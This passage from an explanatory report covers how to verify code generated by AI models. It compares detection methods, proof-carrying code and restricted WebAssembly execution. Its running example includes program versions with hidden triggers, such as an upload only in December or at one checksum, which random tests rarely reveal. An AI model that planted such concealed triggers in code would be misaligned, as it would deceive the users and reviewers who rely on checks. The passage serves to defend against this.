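2. **Ask for simpler code.** Finding a report with the checksum that triggers version H may take a lot of work, and the task gives no reason for such a condition. The verifier can reject the program and ask the model for one without it. This is much easier with generated code than with a finished product from another company.
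3. **Require a guarantee.** If even a rare violation is unacceptable, more runs aren't enough, and the program needs a proof or a language that doesn't allow the effect.

The best method depends on where the evidence of a behaviour can be found.

| Behaviour | Method that detects it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the right report | Run with a test server | The server records the complete request |
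| Upload only in December | Static search, then a run with the clock changed | The upload is visible in the source |
| Upload at one checksum | Static search or an attempted proof | Random inputs almost never trigger it |
| Wrong server in a settings file | Run with the user's settings | The source doesn't contain the name |
| Customer data sent in compressed form | Data-flow tracking, or a run if the request itself is forbidden | A marker search may not recognise the data |
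| File changes by another program or a compiled library | Run with a trace and a state diff | The tool may not have that code |
| Rows added by a database trigger | Database comparison after a run | The rule is in the database |
| Missing permission check | Run as a user without permission | A pattern rule has no faulty line to match |
| Duplicate request after a lost reply | Run with a server that drops its reply | The retry is often inside a library |
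| Run time over 2 seconds | Repeated timed runs | Speed depends on the machine and the server |
| Any network access, for any input | Proof, capability types or a restricted language | Test runs can't cover every input |

A missing permission check can be hard to find by any method. In one task that Yu and colleagues used, any logged-in user of a medical records system could amend a patient's record. The required permission appeared only in another file of the project. A general static rule wouldn't include that policy, and a run would reveal the flaw only if the tester thought to log in as a user without that permission.

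### Guaranteeing that an effect never happens

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Proof-Carrying Code Completions*, propose that a model supply a proof with its code. The program may cause effects only through a small set of approved functions, such as one for opening a file. The user chooses a rule from a list, for example that no file path may contain `..`, which can lead out of the intended directory. The system turns this rule into a precondition on each approved function. The model must prove that every call satisfies the precondition, and a proof checker on the user's side checks the proof before the code runs.

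In the report program, the precondition for sending could be that the address is `http://reports.test/upload`, and the precondition for deleting could be that the path is `/work/report.csv.tmp`. Versions G, H, I and J would fail, because each contains a call that can break a precondition. The checker wouldn't need to know the month or find the right checksum. Version D, which sends the report twice, would pass unless the precondition for sending also required that nothing had been sent yet.

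The researchers built a prototype in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and tried it on one task, adding a file name to a fixed directory. GPT-4's Python solution accepted names such as `../../etc/passwd`. GPT-4's first Dafny solution passed the proof checker.

One small task can't show how well the approach works for larger programs, and the researchers translated the rules into preconditions by hand. The generated function also requires its caller to supply a safe name, so the calling code must do the check and needs its own proof. A function can even pass because its preconditions contradict each other, which means it can never be validly called. The researchers tested for such contradictions separately.

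Models have since become much better at writing proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a substantial proof that one step of a compiler is correct. The researchers gave it a template and high-level guidance, and seldom had to explain the reasoning. An independent program checked the proof, so the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the model, but people still have to check that the proven statement is the right one.

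Another option is to use a language in which the unwanted effect is impossible. In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, McCann (2026) explains why checking ordinary code isn't enough on the platform he studied, which runs Erlang and Elixir programs. These programs can choose at run time which function to call, so McCann argues that a tool that rejected every program it couldn't verify would reject most legitimate ones.

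His system instead compiles each program to a restricted form of WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code. A WebAssembly program has to list every outside function it uses. A checker compares this list with a set of approved functions that have no side effects and issues a signed certificate for that exact file. The system refuses to load a program without a valid certificate. In tests on four programs, verification took 39 to 42 microseconds.

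A program without effects can't send a report, so it returns a description of what should happen. In Python, the idea would look like this:

```python
def plan(report):
    return [
        {"effect": "send", "url": "http://reports.test/upload", "body": report},
        {"effect": "delete", "path": "/work/report.csv.tmp"},
    ]
```

A separate interpreter checks each request in the function's list and carries it out. The function can't read `customers.csv`, because it receives only the report. It also can't count the files in a directory, or behave differently in December unless it is given the date. It could still calculate the report's checksum and add an unwanted request to the list, so the interpreter has to compare every request with the specification before carrying it out.

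McCann's proofs have not been checked by a computer, and they assume that the WebAssembly runtime and several other components work correctly. A certificate also doesn't limit how long the program computes or show that the real server will accept the report, so the program still needs a time limit and a test run.
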